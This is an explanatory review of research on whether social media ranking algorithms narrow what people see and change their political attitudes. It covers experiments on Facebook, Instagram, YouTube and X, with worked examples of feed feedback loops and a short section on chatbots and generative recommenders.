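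People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. When YouGov asked Americans about each type of feed separately in 2023, 76% called chronological feeds a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic ones, so at least 24% approved of both. Many people may want to be able to switch between the two, which a poll can't show if it makes them choose one.

Stated preferences can also conflict with each other. Americans prefer chronological feeds when a pollster asks about feeds in general, but Milli's participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets when they judged them one at a time. People may think of manipulation when asked about algorithms, but when asked about a tweet, they mostly judge whether it is good. The ranked tweets may also have done better because the newest posts from followed accounts are often dull.

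Platforms can rank posts using both people's behaviour and their survey answers. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that this can make users more likely to keep using a platform. Engagement still dominates because platforms have far more records of clicks than survey answers, which makes the answers harder to predict. Companies that sell advertising also have a reason to hesitate if a more satisfying feed would shorten people's visits.

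A company that asks users only about single posts will miss some of what they want from a feed. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed should prioritise. They thought about the feed as a whole, including whether it balanced different perspectives, and some of their answers reflected what they thought other people should see. A user could say yes to ten posts from one party and no to ten from the other, and still want a feed with both.

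Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matched to people's values could become "value echo chambers", but also speculated that many people do care about seeing diverse content, which could change the result of ranking by stated preference. Milli's third feed removed the other side because it used only answers about individual tweets. To find out whether people wanted this, the researchers would have had to show them the finished feed and ask about it.

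## Do algorithms narrow what people see?

In the largest studies of Facebook, ranking either made people's political news slightly more one-sided than what their contacts shared or made no overall difference. People's choices of friends and outlets mattered more. Researchers have found that the algorithms on Google Search and YouTube narrow what people see even less.

Whether a feed is narrow depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a user's friends share 100 political articles in a week, 30 of them from the other side of politics. The feed shows the user 20 of these, including five from the other side, and the user opens four, all from their own side. Ranking has cut the other side's share from 30% to 25%, and the user's own choices have cut it from 25% to zero. But if the user previously read only a newspaper that printed nothing from the other side, the feed is broader than the newspaper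 it replaced. A test of the filter bubble claim therefore needs a baseline and must separate what the platform showed from what the user chose to read.

A study of whether algorithms narrow what people see has to specify which kind of variety it measures. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) distinguishes the variety within one person's selection from the differences between people. It cites research in which traditional recommenders made users more alike without much reducing the variety each one got. If everyone watches the same mixture of popular videos, the differences between people shrink, which is nearly the opposite of Pariser's fear that personalization would isolate people in separate bubbles.

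Broad categories can hide narrowing too. A feed divided equally between sport, cooking and news looks varied, even if all the sport is about one football club. The same paper cites evidence that people's selections converge within subcategories, and that young and male users are especially susceptible. Short-video feeds are a particular concern because they consist almost entirely of recommendations and have an enormous supply of near-identical videos.

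### How a feed could narrow

Suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of posts about two subjects, A and B. The user clicks on 60% of the A posts and 40% of the B posts, and these rates never change. For the next round, the platform copies the user's clicks: if 60% of the clicks went to A, then 60% of the new feed is A. If s is A's current share, its next share is:

0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s))

In the second round there are more A posts to click on, so A gets an even larger share of the clicks. The user's mild preference keeps compounding:

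| A's share of the feed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed copies the clicks | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| A fifth of places are random | 50% | 58% | 64% | 68% | 71% | 76% |

The platform has mistaken the effect of its own earlier selection for the user's taste. It could avoid this by comparing click rates, meaning the share of the posts shown of each kind that the user clicks. These rates are always 60% for A and 40% for the other kind, so a feed that showed posts in those proportions would stay at 60% A.

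Another remedy is to reserve a fifth of the places for random posts, half of them about B. A's share then levels off at about 76%, and even a user who clicked only on A would get 10% B. Engagement falls from 60 clicks per 100 posts to about 55. How many places to reserve, if any, depends on how much the designer values variety compared with clicks.

The example assumes that the user never gets bored with A and never looks for B elsewhere. Simulation studies make more realistic assumptions, but their results still depend on those assumptions. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) describes a 2021 simulation that used real political news and two common types of recommender. Simulated users who started with extreme news then got even more extreme news. The recommenders were least accurate for users whose views differed from topic to topic,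 and often gave them news with the same slant on every topic. Someone who wanted strict gun laws and low taxes might get left-wing articles on both.

The simulation in *The Amplification Paradox*, discussed earlier, had the opposite result because its simulated users had little interest in niche videos. Other researchers take narrowing for granted. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) proposes a measure that takes users' behaviour into account, but in describing the problem it already states that the diversity of recommendations "is generally expected to decrease" over time. Simulations can show which designs could narrow a feed, but measurement is needed to find out whether existing platforms do so.

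### What Facebook's ranking removed in 2014

The best-known measurement is *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, published in 2015 by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who all worked for Facebook. They studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics in their profiles, and 226,000 news articles shared between July 2014 and January 2015. They classified each article by the politics of the people who shared it, so an article shared mostly by conservatives counted as conservative.

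They then followed the articles from what friends shared to what appeared in the feed and what people clicked on. The researchers' blog post, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), gives the share of news from the other side at each stage:

| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| News shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| News shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| News shown in the feed | 22% | 33% |
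| News clicked on | 20% | 29% |

By far the largest drop for liberals came from their choice of friends. Ranking took away about one percentage point for each group.

Summaries of the study give very different figures for the same result. The paper reports that ranking made liberals 8% less likely, and conservatives 5% less likely, to see an article from the other side that their friends had shared. Quartz's *Facebook's "proof" that it's not a political echo chamber* gives the reductions as 1.5% and 1%, which is also correct if these are percentage points of the feed. For liberals, the paper puts the other side's share at 24% of what friends shared, and an 8% lower chance of seeing those articles reduces it to about 22.5% of the feed. But a summary that *Science* attached to the paper says that people saw roughly 15% less news from the other side because of ranking and clicked on 70% less.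 Those figures match neither the paper's text nor the shares in the table.

The paper concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than algorithms did. After accounting for ranking, liberals were 6% less likely to click on an article from the other side than on one from their own, and conservatives were 17% less likely. The conclusion holds for conservatives, but for liberals ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. Pariser pointed this out in a reply published by Gizmodo, but admitted that the effect of ranking was smaller than he would have guessed.

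The two causes are also hard to separate. Facebook used people's past clicks to rank their feeds, and the ranking affected what they clicked on next. Social Media Collective's *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study* (2015) cites the researchers' own figures, which show that a link at the top of the feed was about 10–15% more likely to be clicked than the same link in 40th place. Critics quoted by Fortune (2015) argued that ranking magnifies people's existing tendency to avoid opposing views, so it makes little sense to treat the two as competing causes. Facebook also influences whom users befriend by suggesting friends to them. Messing later accepted that the paper had ignored this.

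The sample was also unusual. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), a follow-up on Messing's website, reports that 25% of active American adults on Facebook gave an identifiable political position in their profiles, while the company's blog post reports that 9% of users did. Either way, the sample excluded most users. Those included were more active on Facebook and more likely to be men. They may also have been more interested in politics, in which case the results provide little evidence about people who rarely see political news.

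An experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2019), participants received random offers to subscribe to conservative or liberal news outlets on Facebook. Among people who accepted, Facebook was less likely to show posts from outlets that opposed their views than from outlets that shared them. They had subscribed to these outlets, so their choice of contacts can't explain the gap. Their earlier behaviour still could, if Facebook ranked opposing posts lower because they had tended to ignore them.

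### The dispute over the 2020 data

Academics and Meta staff repeated the measurement on a much larger scale during the 2020 US election. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), by González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, covers 208 million users. It uses a segregation index that is 0 if liberals and conservatives see the same news and 1 if they see no news in common. The researchers reported that segregation was high, and that it was higher in the news people saw after ranking than in the news they could have seen, and higher still in the news they engaged with.

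Messing, who had left Facebook by then, disputed the part about ranking in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). The researchers had calculated the index by website and by individual page, and it rose after ranking only in the website version. If a video site has two political videos, one seen only by liberals and the other only by conservatives, the two groups are completely segregated by page, but the index by website is 0 because both groups visited the same site.

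In a longer article, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing suggested that ranking may have favoured ordinary news sites over mixed ones such as YouTube and Reddit. This would raise the index calculated by website even if people's news had become no more one-sided. González-Bailón and colleagues had themselves warned that counting by website understates segregation, so calculating the index by page is better.

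González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall result by page combines opposite effects. After ranking, links from friends and Facebook Pages were more segregated, while links from Facebook groups were much less segregated. They also pointed out that a separate measure of how far people's news clustered at the political extremes rose after ranking by both methods. Ranking therefore probably narrowed the political news of people who got it from friends and Pages, and broadened it for people who got it from groups. The researchers didn't know why groups were different.

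Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one also gives mixed results. A related experiment in 2020 found that ranking increased the share of posts from like-minded sources, but that share counts all posts, including holiday photos from friends with the same politics. According to Messing, ranking reduced political posts from like-minded sources, as well as political material in general.

### How many people are in a bubble?

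*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured what all active American adults on Facebook saw in the summer of 2020. It used Facebook's estimate of each user's politics and scored Pages and groups by the politics of their audiences. For the median user, 50.4% of posts came from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% came from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources without a clear leaning.

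The median hides large differences between people:

| Share of posts from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 20.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| Under 25% | 23.1% |

About one in five Facebook users was in something like a bubble, and the share rose to 29% when only political posts were counted. Daily users were hardly more likely to be in one than other users. But fewer than a third of users got at least a quarter of their posts from the other political side.

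These figures describe what was in people's feeds, but not how much of the one-sidedness came from ranking. The researchers also tested how much ranking can change a feed. For three months, they demoted everything from like-minded sources in some participants' feeds. The share of posts from those sources fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the freed space went to sources without a clear leaning. Posts from the other side increased only modestly, because a platform that ranks mainly followed accounts can't show much from the other side to people who don't follow it.

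The results of the 2020 experiments may not apply to other years. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) notes that Facebook made emergency "break-glass" changes to its news feed while the experiments were running. Since then, Facebook has also filled more of the feed with posts from strangers. These posts could narrow a feed further or introduce views that none of the user's friends hold.

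### Different articles from the same newspaper

Articles from the same outlet can differ in political slant, though many studies assume they don't. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on experts' ratings and used it to score the slant of about a million articles that roughly 100 American outlets published in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. A Democrat and a Republican who both read the New York Times may therefore be reading articles with different slants, such as columns by a left-wing writer and a right-wing one.

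On Facebook, the average article Republicans clicked on and the average article Democrats clicked on differed in political slant by 89% of the distance between an average New York Times article and an average Fox News article. Scoring each article by its outlet's average slant missed about a third of the difference between Republicans' and Democrats' clicks. Earlier studies that scored outlets rather than individual articles and found fairly mixed news diets probably made people's reading look more balanced than it was.

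Most of this gap, 83%, was already present in the articles that appeared in people's feeds, before anyone clicked. This need not contradict the 2015 study, because the contents of a feed depend on friends and followed Pages as well as ranking. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that if people saw only what their friends shared, the gap in what they saw would be at least 60% of its actual size. Ranking, followed Pages and everything else could therefore account for at most 40%. This rough calculation leaves out how people would change their behaviour, and it relies on friendship data from the 2015 study.

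The researchers also had browsing records that showed how people reached the news. They compared the average slant of what registered Republicans and Democrats read, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5:

| How the visit began | Gap between the parties | Gap within the same outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Outlet's own homepage | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The gap was much smaller for visits that began with a search engine (0.10). People who went straight to a homepage were almost as divided as those who came from social media, because they had chosen different outlets. Someone who gives up Facebook and goes back to a favourite newspaper's homepage may therefore get news about as one-sided as before. People who came from social media also read different articles from the same outlet, although the statistical evidence for this is weak.

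### Google Search and YouTube

Personalisation changes search results less than Pariser's original example, a search engine, suggests. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Does Facebook drive political polarization?*, a 2013 Northeastern University study found that personalisation accounted for differences in 11.7% of Google results on average.

Robertson and colleagues recorded which results Google showed people and which ones they followed. Northeastern University reports that they analysed 102,114 results for 275 participants in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 participants in 2020. Participants' politics had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news Google showed them, but a more consistent relationship with how much of it they chose to follow. Strong partisans on both sides engaged with much more partisan and unreliable news than Google had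 shown them. The researchers, quoted by Tech Policy Press, thought Google contributed little to this compared with direct visits and links from other sites.

This is good evidence against a strong filter bubble on Google in those years, but the study also found that Google showed some participants highly partisan and unreliable news. Robertson told Quartz that independent researchers had not looked closely enough at search engines. People's politics also affect what they search for. Somebody who searches for "border crisis" will get different pages from somebody who searches for "refugee rights", even without personalisation.

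It is hard to know what people would have watched on YouTube without recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) addressed this with bots that copied real people's viewing. They used 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans, 93 from people whose news viewing was mostly far-right and the rest from people who watched centrist news. For each history, four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three watched only what YouTube recommended. One chose the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video, and one a random homepage video.

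On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that followed the person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Another test with far-left viewers gave similar results. The bots' viewing also didn't become more extreme over time, which would have happened if YouTube had simply copied clicks like the feed in the example.

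The researchers then tested whether viewers could stop getting far-right recommendations by changing what they watched. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. The sidebar became neutral within about 30 moderate videos. The homepage changed more slowly. It still recommended a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones, and it took even longer to change for bots that had started with 120 far-right videos. Viewers who change their minds can therefore move away from far-right recommendations, but they will keep seeing some for a while.

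This is the strongest design of any YouTube study here because it compares recommendations with a real person's behaviour. But YouTube's recommendations may have already influenced that behaviour, since the person had been using the site with them. Hosseinmardi's team also scored whole channels, which could hide differences between videos, just as scoring whole outlets does. They measured partisanship rather than variety, so a recommender that replaced every political video with near-identical non-political ones would count as moderating.

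The experiments used bots in 2023, so they didn't test the system YouTube had before it changed its algorithm in 2019. YouTube said the 2019 changes cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. If those changes caused the moderating effect, the designers' priorities reduced the narrowing, and different priorities could bring it back.

### Similar friends, mixed news

People whose social media friends are mostly like-minded can still get more varied news there than elsewhere. In the 2015 Facebook study, conservatives made up about 20% of the median liberal's friends with a stated political side, and liberals made up about 18% of the median conservative's. Such a network still supplies some news from the other side, while a favourite newspaper may supply almost none.

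Flaxman, Goel and Rao studied the browsing records of 50,000 regular news readers from the spring of 2013. According to The Journalist's Resource's summary of their working paper, news from social media and search engines was associated with higher segregation between people, but also with more exposure to opposing views. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose news is scored from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right). A left-leaning reader goes straight to a newspaper scored −1, and a right-leaning reader to one scored 1. They are 2 points apart, and neither reads anything from the other side. On social media, eight of the left-leaning reader's ten articles score −2 and the other two score 1, for an average of −1.4. If the right-leaning reader's articles mirror these, the two readers are now 2.8 points apart, but each gets a fifth of their news from the other side.

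Flaxman's team also found that in 2013 social media and search accounted for a fairly small part of people's online news, because most readers went directly to a few favourite outlets. By 2025, according to Braghieri and colleagues, 54% of American adults said they got news from social media, more than from any other source. Flaxman's team may also have underestimated segregation, because they scored outlets instead of articles.

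In a survey reported by Reason (2017), most Americans did not get news from both the left and the right, but people who used social media were much more likely to do so than others. This is only a correlation, and people who are keen on news may use more news sources of every kind, including social media.

Some researchers read this literature very differently. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) says that Pariser's idea "has held up well empirically", citing a study in which a common type of recommender reduced the diversity of content over time, and the 2015 Facebook study, which found a real but small effect. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a filter bubble. There is plenty of evidence for filter bubbles if the term covers any reduction in variety, but the measurements contradict the stronger claim that software cuts most people off from opposing views.

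### Contact with the other side's worst

Counts of exposure to opposing views don't distinguish arguments from insults. In the TikTok audit described earlier, most of the opposing material that reached Democratic accounts attacked their party. By the usual measures, those accounts still had more diverse feeds than the Republican accounts, though few people who worry about filter bubbles want that kind of diversity.

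Large, traditional news outlets are one place where the two sides meet, because their audiences overlap the most. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* examined the civility of the comments that such outlets attract on Twitter and Facebook. A platform that rewards replies, as Twitter did, can also give people a lot of contact with their opponents, mostly through arguments.

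When Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third, participants saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. This suggests that a good deal of the incivility had come from like-minded sources, perhaps as insults aimed at the other side. A feed could therefore be both narrow and hostile, and a platform wouldn't have to hide opponents' posts to make it less hostile.

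### AI search and chatbots

None of these measurements covers AI search or chatbots. The most recent Google measurement dates from 2020, when a search still mainly returned a list of links. Robertson's participants narrowed their news by choosing among those links. A chatbot that gives a single answer makes much of that choice for the reader, who can't easily tell what it has left out.

Chatbots could narrow people's information in two ways. They could tailor answers to each user's views, creating a filter bubble, or give everyone the same one-sided answer. In the Washington Post test mentioned earlier, GPT-5.5 usually argued one side of a political question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually gave both. Someone who relies on GPT-5.5 could therefore see far fewer opposing arguments than someone who relies on Gemini. The test doesn't show whether either model adapts its answers to the person asking.

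A researcher could test whether chatbots narrow what people see with a version of the YouTube experiment. The researcher would build up opposite political histories on two accounts with the same chatbot, then ask identical questions from each. Any consistent difference in the answers would come from personalisation. The researcher could then ask about the same subjects in the words that real partisans use, to show how much narrowing comes from the way people phrase their questions. The arguments on the first page of ordinary search results could serve as a baseline.

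Language models are also changing how recommendations are made. In a *generative recommender*, each item has a code whose parts run from general to specific, and the model produces the code of the next item much as a chatbot produces the next word. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* tested such a system with users simulated by a language model and found that recommendations concentrated on a limited set of codes. Measuring variety at each level of the code can show where it is lost, which would help engineers fix the problem. But simulated users may not get bored or go elsewhere as real ones do.

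The same technology could broaden what people see. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* proposes an AI that starts a conversation with users who only vaguely know what they want, and helps them find subjects they had never considered. The paper criticizes existing methods for adding variety to a feed without telling users or giving them any say in it. A conversation gives them a say, though the designer still decides when the AI starts one and which unfamiliar subjects it offers.

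## Does changing a feed change what people think?

Most experiments that change people's feeds have found little or no change in their political attitudes. The clearest exceptions are two experiments on X. One changed how warmly participants felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and the other moved participants' views on policy and current events slightly to the right.

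In all of these experiments, researchers assigned people to different feeds at random. Without random assignment, it would be hard to tell whether the feed had changed people's views, because people who get a lot of hostile political posts may have been hostile already.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta staff and outside academics ran three experiments on people's feeds around the US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a professor invited to assess the project's rigour, called the studies rigorous and ethical but said that Meta had "set the agenda" (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

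In the first experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People then spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. But there was no significant change in affective polarisation, how far people disagreed on issues, what they knew about the election or whether they voted.

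The second experiment removed every reshared post from some people's Facebook feeds. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) expected this to reduce polarisation, since inflammatory posts often spread by resharing. The participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but were no less polarised. They also knew less about the news, although the paper leaves some doubt about whether this drop in knowledge would hold for Facebook users in general.

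The third was the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, with 23,377 participants, that cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. The researchers compared the two groups on eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were and belief in false claims. On seven of the eight, the estimated effect was no more than 0.03 standard deviations in either direction, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. The eighth estimate, for views of the candidates, was 0.056 and less precise. The researchers also estimated 272 effects in particular kinds of people, such as those with strong views or little political knowledge, and none was statistically significant.

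Nyhan's team suggested several reasons for these results. Posts about politics made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw on Facebook, and most people also get information from television and friends. Persuading people is hard, perhaps especially in the last weeks of a bitter campaign. The researchers also tested only a reduction in like-minded posts, because an increase might have done harm. An increase could have a larger effect than a reduction.

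A fourth experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, had some of them deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. Those who left Facebook reported slightly less support for Trump when asked how they had voted, but the difference did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for significance. So even removing the whole platform, including its ranking, had at most a small effect over six weeks.

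### The emergency measures

While these experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, largely to slow false claims of voter fraud. The reports on the experiments did not describe these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation.

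Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi's team found in separate Facebook data that untrustworthy sources' share of news views dropped by about 24% after the election, probably because of the emergency changes. Suppose a chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed 59. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's number by 24%, it would have contained about 78 without them. Ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy posts, but by about 22% instead of 41%.

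That calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The drop in the data also only partly overlaps with the experiment, and it continued until March 2021, well after the experiment ended.

Beckwith (2024), in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*, summarises a reply in which Guess's team accepted that the ranked feed had changed during the experiment. The team said the change could limit how far the results apply elsewhere but did not invalidate them, because the study had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time.

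The random assignment still shows what the chronological feed did compared with the emergency version of the ranked one. But most people who read that "Facebook's algorithm" had no effect on polarisation would assume this meant the algorithm Facebook normally uses. If the normal one is more divisive, turning it off might have had a larger effect on attitudes. Nobody has tested this, because Bagchi's team measured what people saw, not what they thought.

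The public still doesn't know exactly what most of the 63 changes did or when they applied. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked memo that covers twelve of them. Jackson, a former congressional investigator, co-wrote the memo. One change demoted posts in proportion to the software's estimate of the probability that they were hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely to be hate speech lost 60% of its distribution. Facebook dropped this change in early December and brought it back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 30 November, it also stopped demoting claims of voter fraud. Researchers surveyed participants in both November and December, so the "ranked feed" in the experiments changed between the two surveys.

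### More partisan videos on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the effect of more partisan recommendations, which Nyhan's team had avoided. They built a site that looked and worked like YouTube so they could control its recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they gave some participants recommendations that imitated a filter bubble or a "rabbit hole", in which each video leads to a more extreme one.

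In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched videos for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their views. The recommendations substantially changed what people chose to watch, but the researchers detected no polarising effect on their attitudes.

This is good evidence that one session of slanted recommendations doesn't make most people more extreme. It is much weaker evidence about the usual rabbit-hole story, in which somebody watches nightly for months and gradually comes to trust a few channels, and the paper's title limits its claim to the "short-term."

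### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the tone of people's feeds rather than the political side that posts came from. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that reordered the For You feed as it loaded, without X's involvement.

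A language model gave each political post one point for each attitude it expressed from a list of eight that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy. These included hostility to the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. Posts with four or more points counted as hostile. They made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment.

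The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days, then altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved all hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds, that matched the participant's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds the extension didn't alter.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
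|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved per person per day | 85 | 11 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

All ratings in the table run from 0 to 100. Someone who had rated the other party at 25 degrees would have ended at about 27 after a week with few hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that this change is about as large as three years' growth in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes a small change sound large, but it also shows how slowly these feelings usually change.

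The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of moving hostile posts down could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and questions asked inside the feed produced similar results. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no difference in their experience of X, which means few could have been tailoring their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted.

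Adding 11 posts a day had about as large an effect as moving 85 down. This could mean that adding hostile posts does more harm than removing them does good, as Nyhan's team had suspected for like-minded posts. The result could also be due to chance, given the wide margins of error, or to the fact that all the added posts came from the participant's own side.

Nobody knows how long the warmth lasted, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. The changes in anger and sadness showed up in surveys within the feed but not in the final one. The participants were also easier to influence through politics than most people, because the researchers accepted only those with at least some political content in their feeds and asked them to use X every day. On average, 32% of the posts they saw were about politics or social issues.

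### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The experiments on Facebook took away a ranking system that people had used for years. If ranking had already influenced them, removing it for three months might not undo the effect. The economist Philine Widmer and three colleagues suspected this, according to PsyPost (2026), so they tested both turning ranking on and turning it off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

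In the summer of 2023, researchers recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. About 76% already used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. They assigned each person at random to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

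This produced two experiments. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, half switched the algorithm on. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, half switched it off:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities (average share chosen) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
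| Had no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to emphasise issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, to reject the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, and to view Ukraine's president negatively. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, their answers shifted by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

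Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these views. This second experiment was about three times as large as the first, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers close to those of people who had used the ranked feed all along. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

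The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Ranking raised the share of conservative posts more than the share of liberal posts, although liberal posts remained more common in both feeds. The share of news fell by more than half, by far the largest change. Someone who switched the algorithm on therefore saw more about the Trump investigations from activists and less from reporters.

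Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why switching the ranked feed on had a different effect from switching it off. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Someone who finds an activist through the ranked feed and follows them will keep seeing that activist's posts in a chronological feed. To check this, the researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds would have shown at the end of the study. The feeds of people who had switched the ranked feed on would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

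This explanation also fits the Facebook results, because the people who lost their ranked feeds in 2020 kept the friends, Pages and groups that Facebook had helped them find. But nobody has tested it on Facebook, which would be hard because few users there start from a chronological feed.

The figures on newly followed accounts come from only 556 of the people who started with the chronological feed. The researchers' main caveat is that people who started with that feed had deliberately chosen it, so they may have cared more about control or reacted differently to the same posts. They were slightly older and better educated than those who started with the ranked feed, and more of them used X for news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics didn't change the results, but reweighting can't adjust for unmeasured personality traits. Many of the chronological feed users had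 probably also used the ranked feed before 2023, so the experiment may not show the effect of first exposure to it.

The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. Democrats' views hardly changed, even though conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts in their feeds. Ranking seems to have changed the views of people who were already open to conservative ideas.

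The experiment doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre, sees the shift in opinion as a by-product of ranking for attention. The ranked posts had almost five times as many likes on average as the chronological ones, which is consistent with this view. Gauthier's team adds that the effects depend partly on the platform owner's preferences, so the result could differ under another owner or in another year.

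### How far do the results conflict?

Headlines about these studies contradict each other more than the studies do:

| Experiment | Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order | 3 months | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | No reshares | 3 months | None detected |
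| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube | More partisan videos | 23 minutes | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and news |
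| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |

The only change that researchers tried on both Meta's platforms and X was replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one, and they detected no effect on political attitudes on either. Gauthier did find an effect from switching the algorithm on. Nobody has replicated that result, but no experiment contradicts it.

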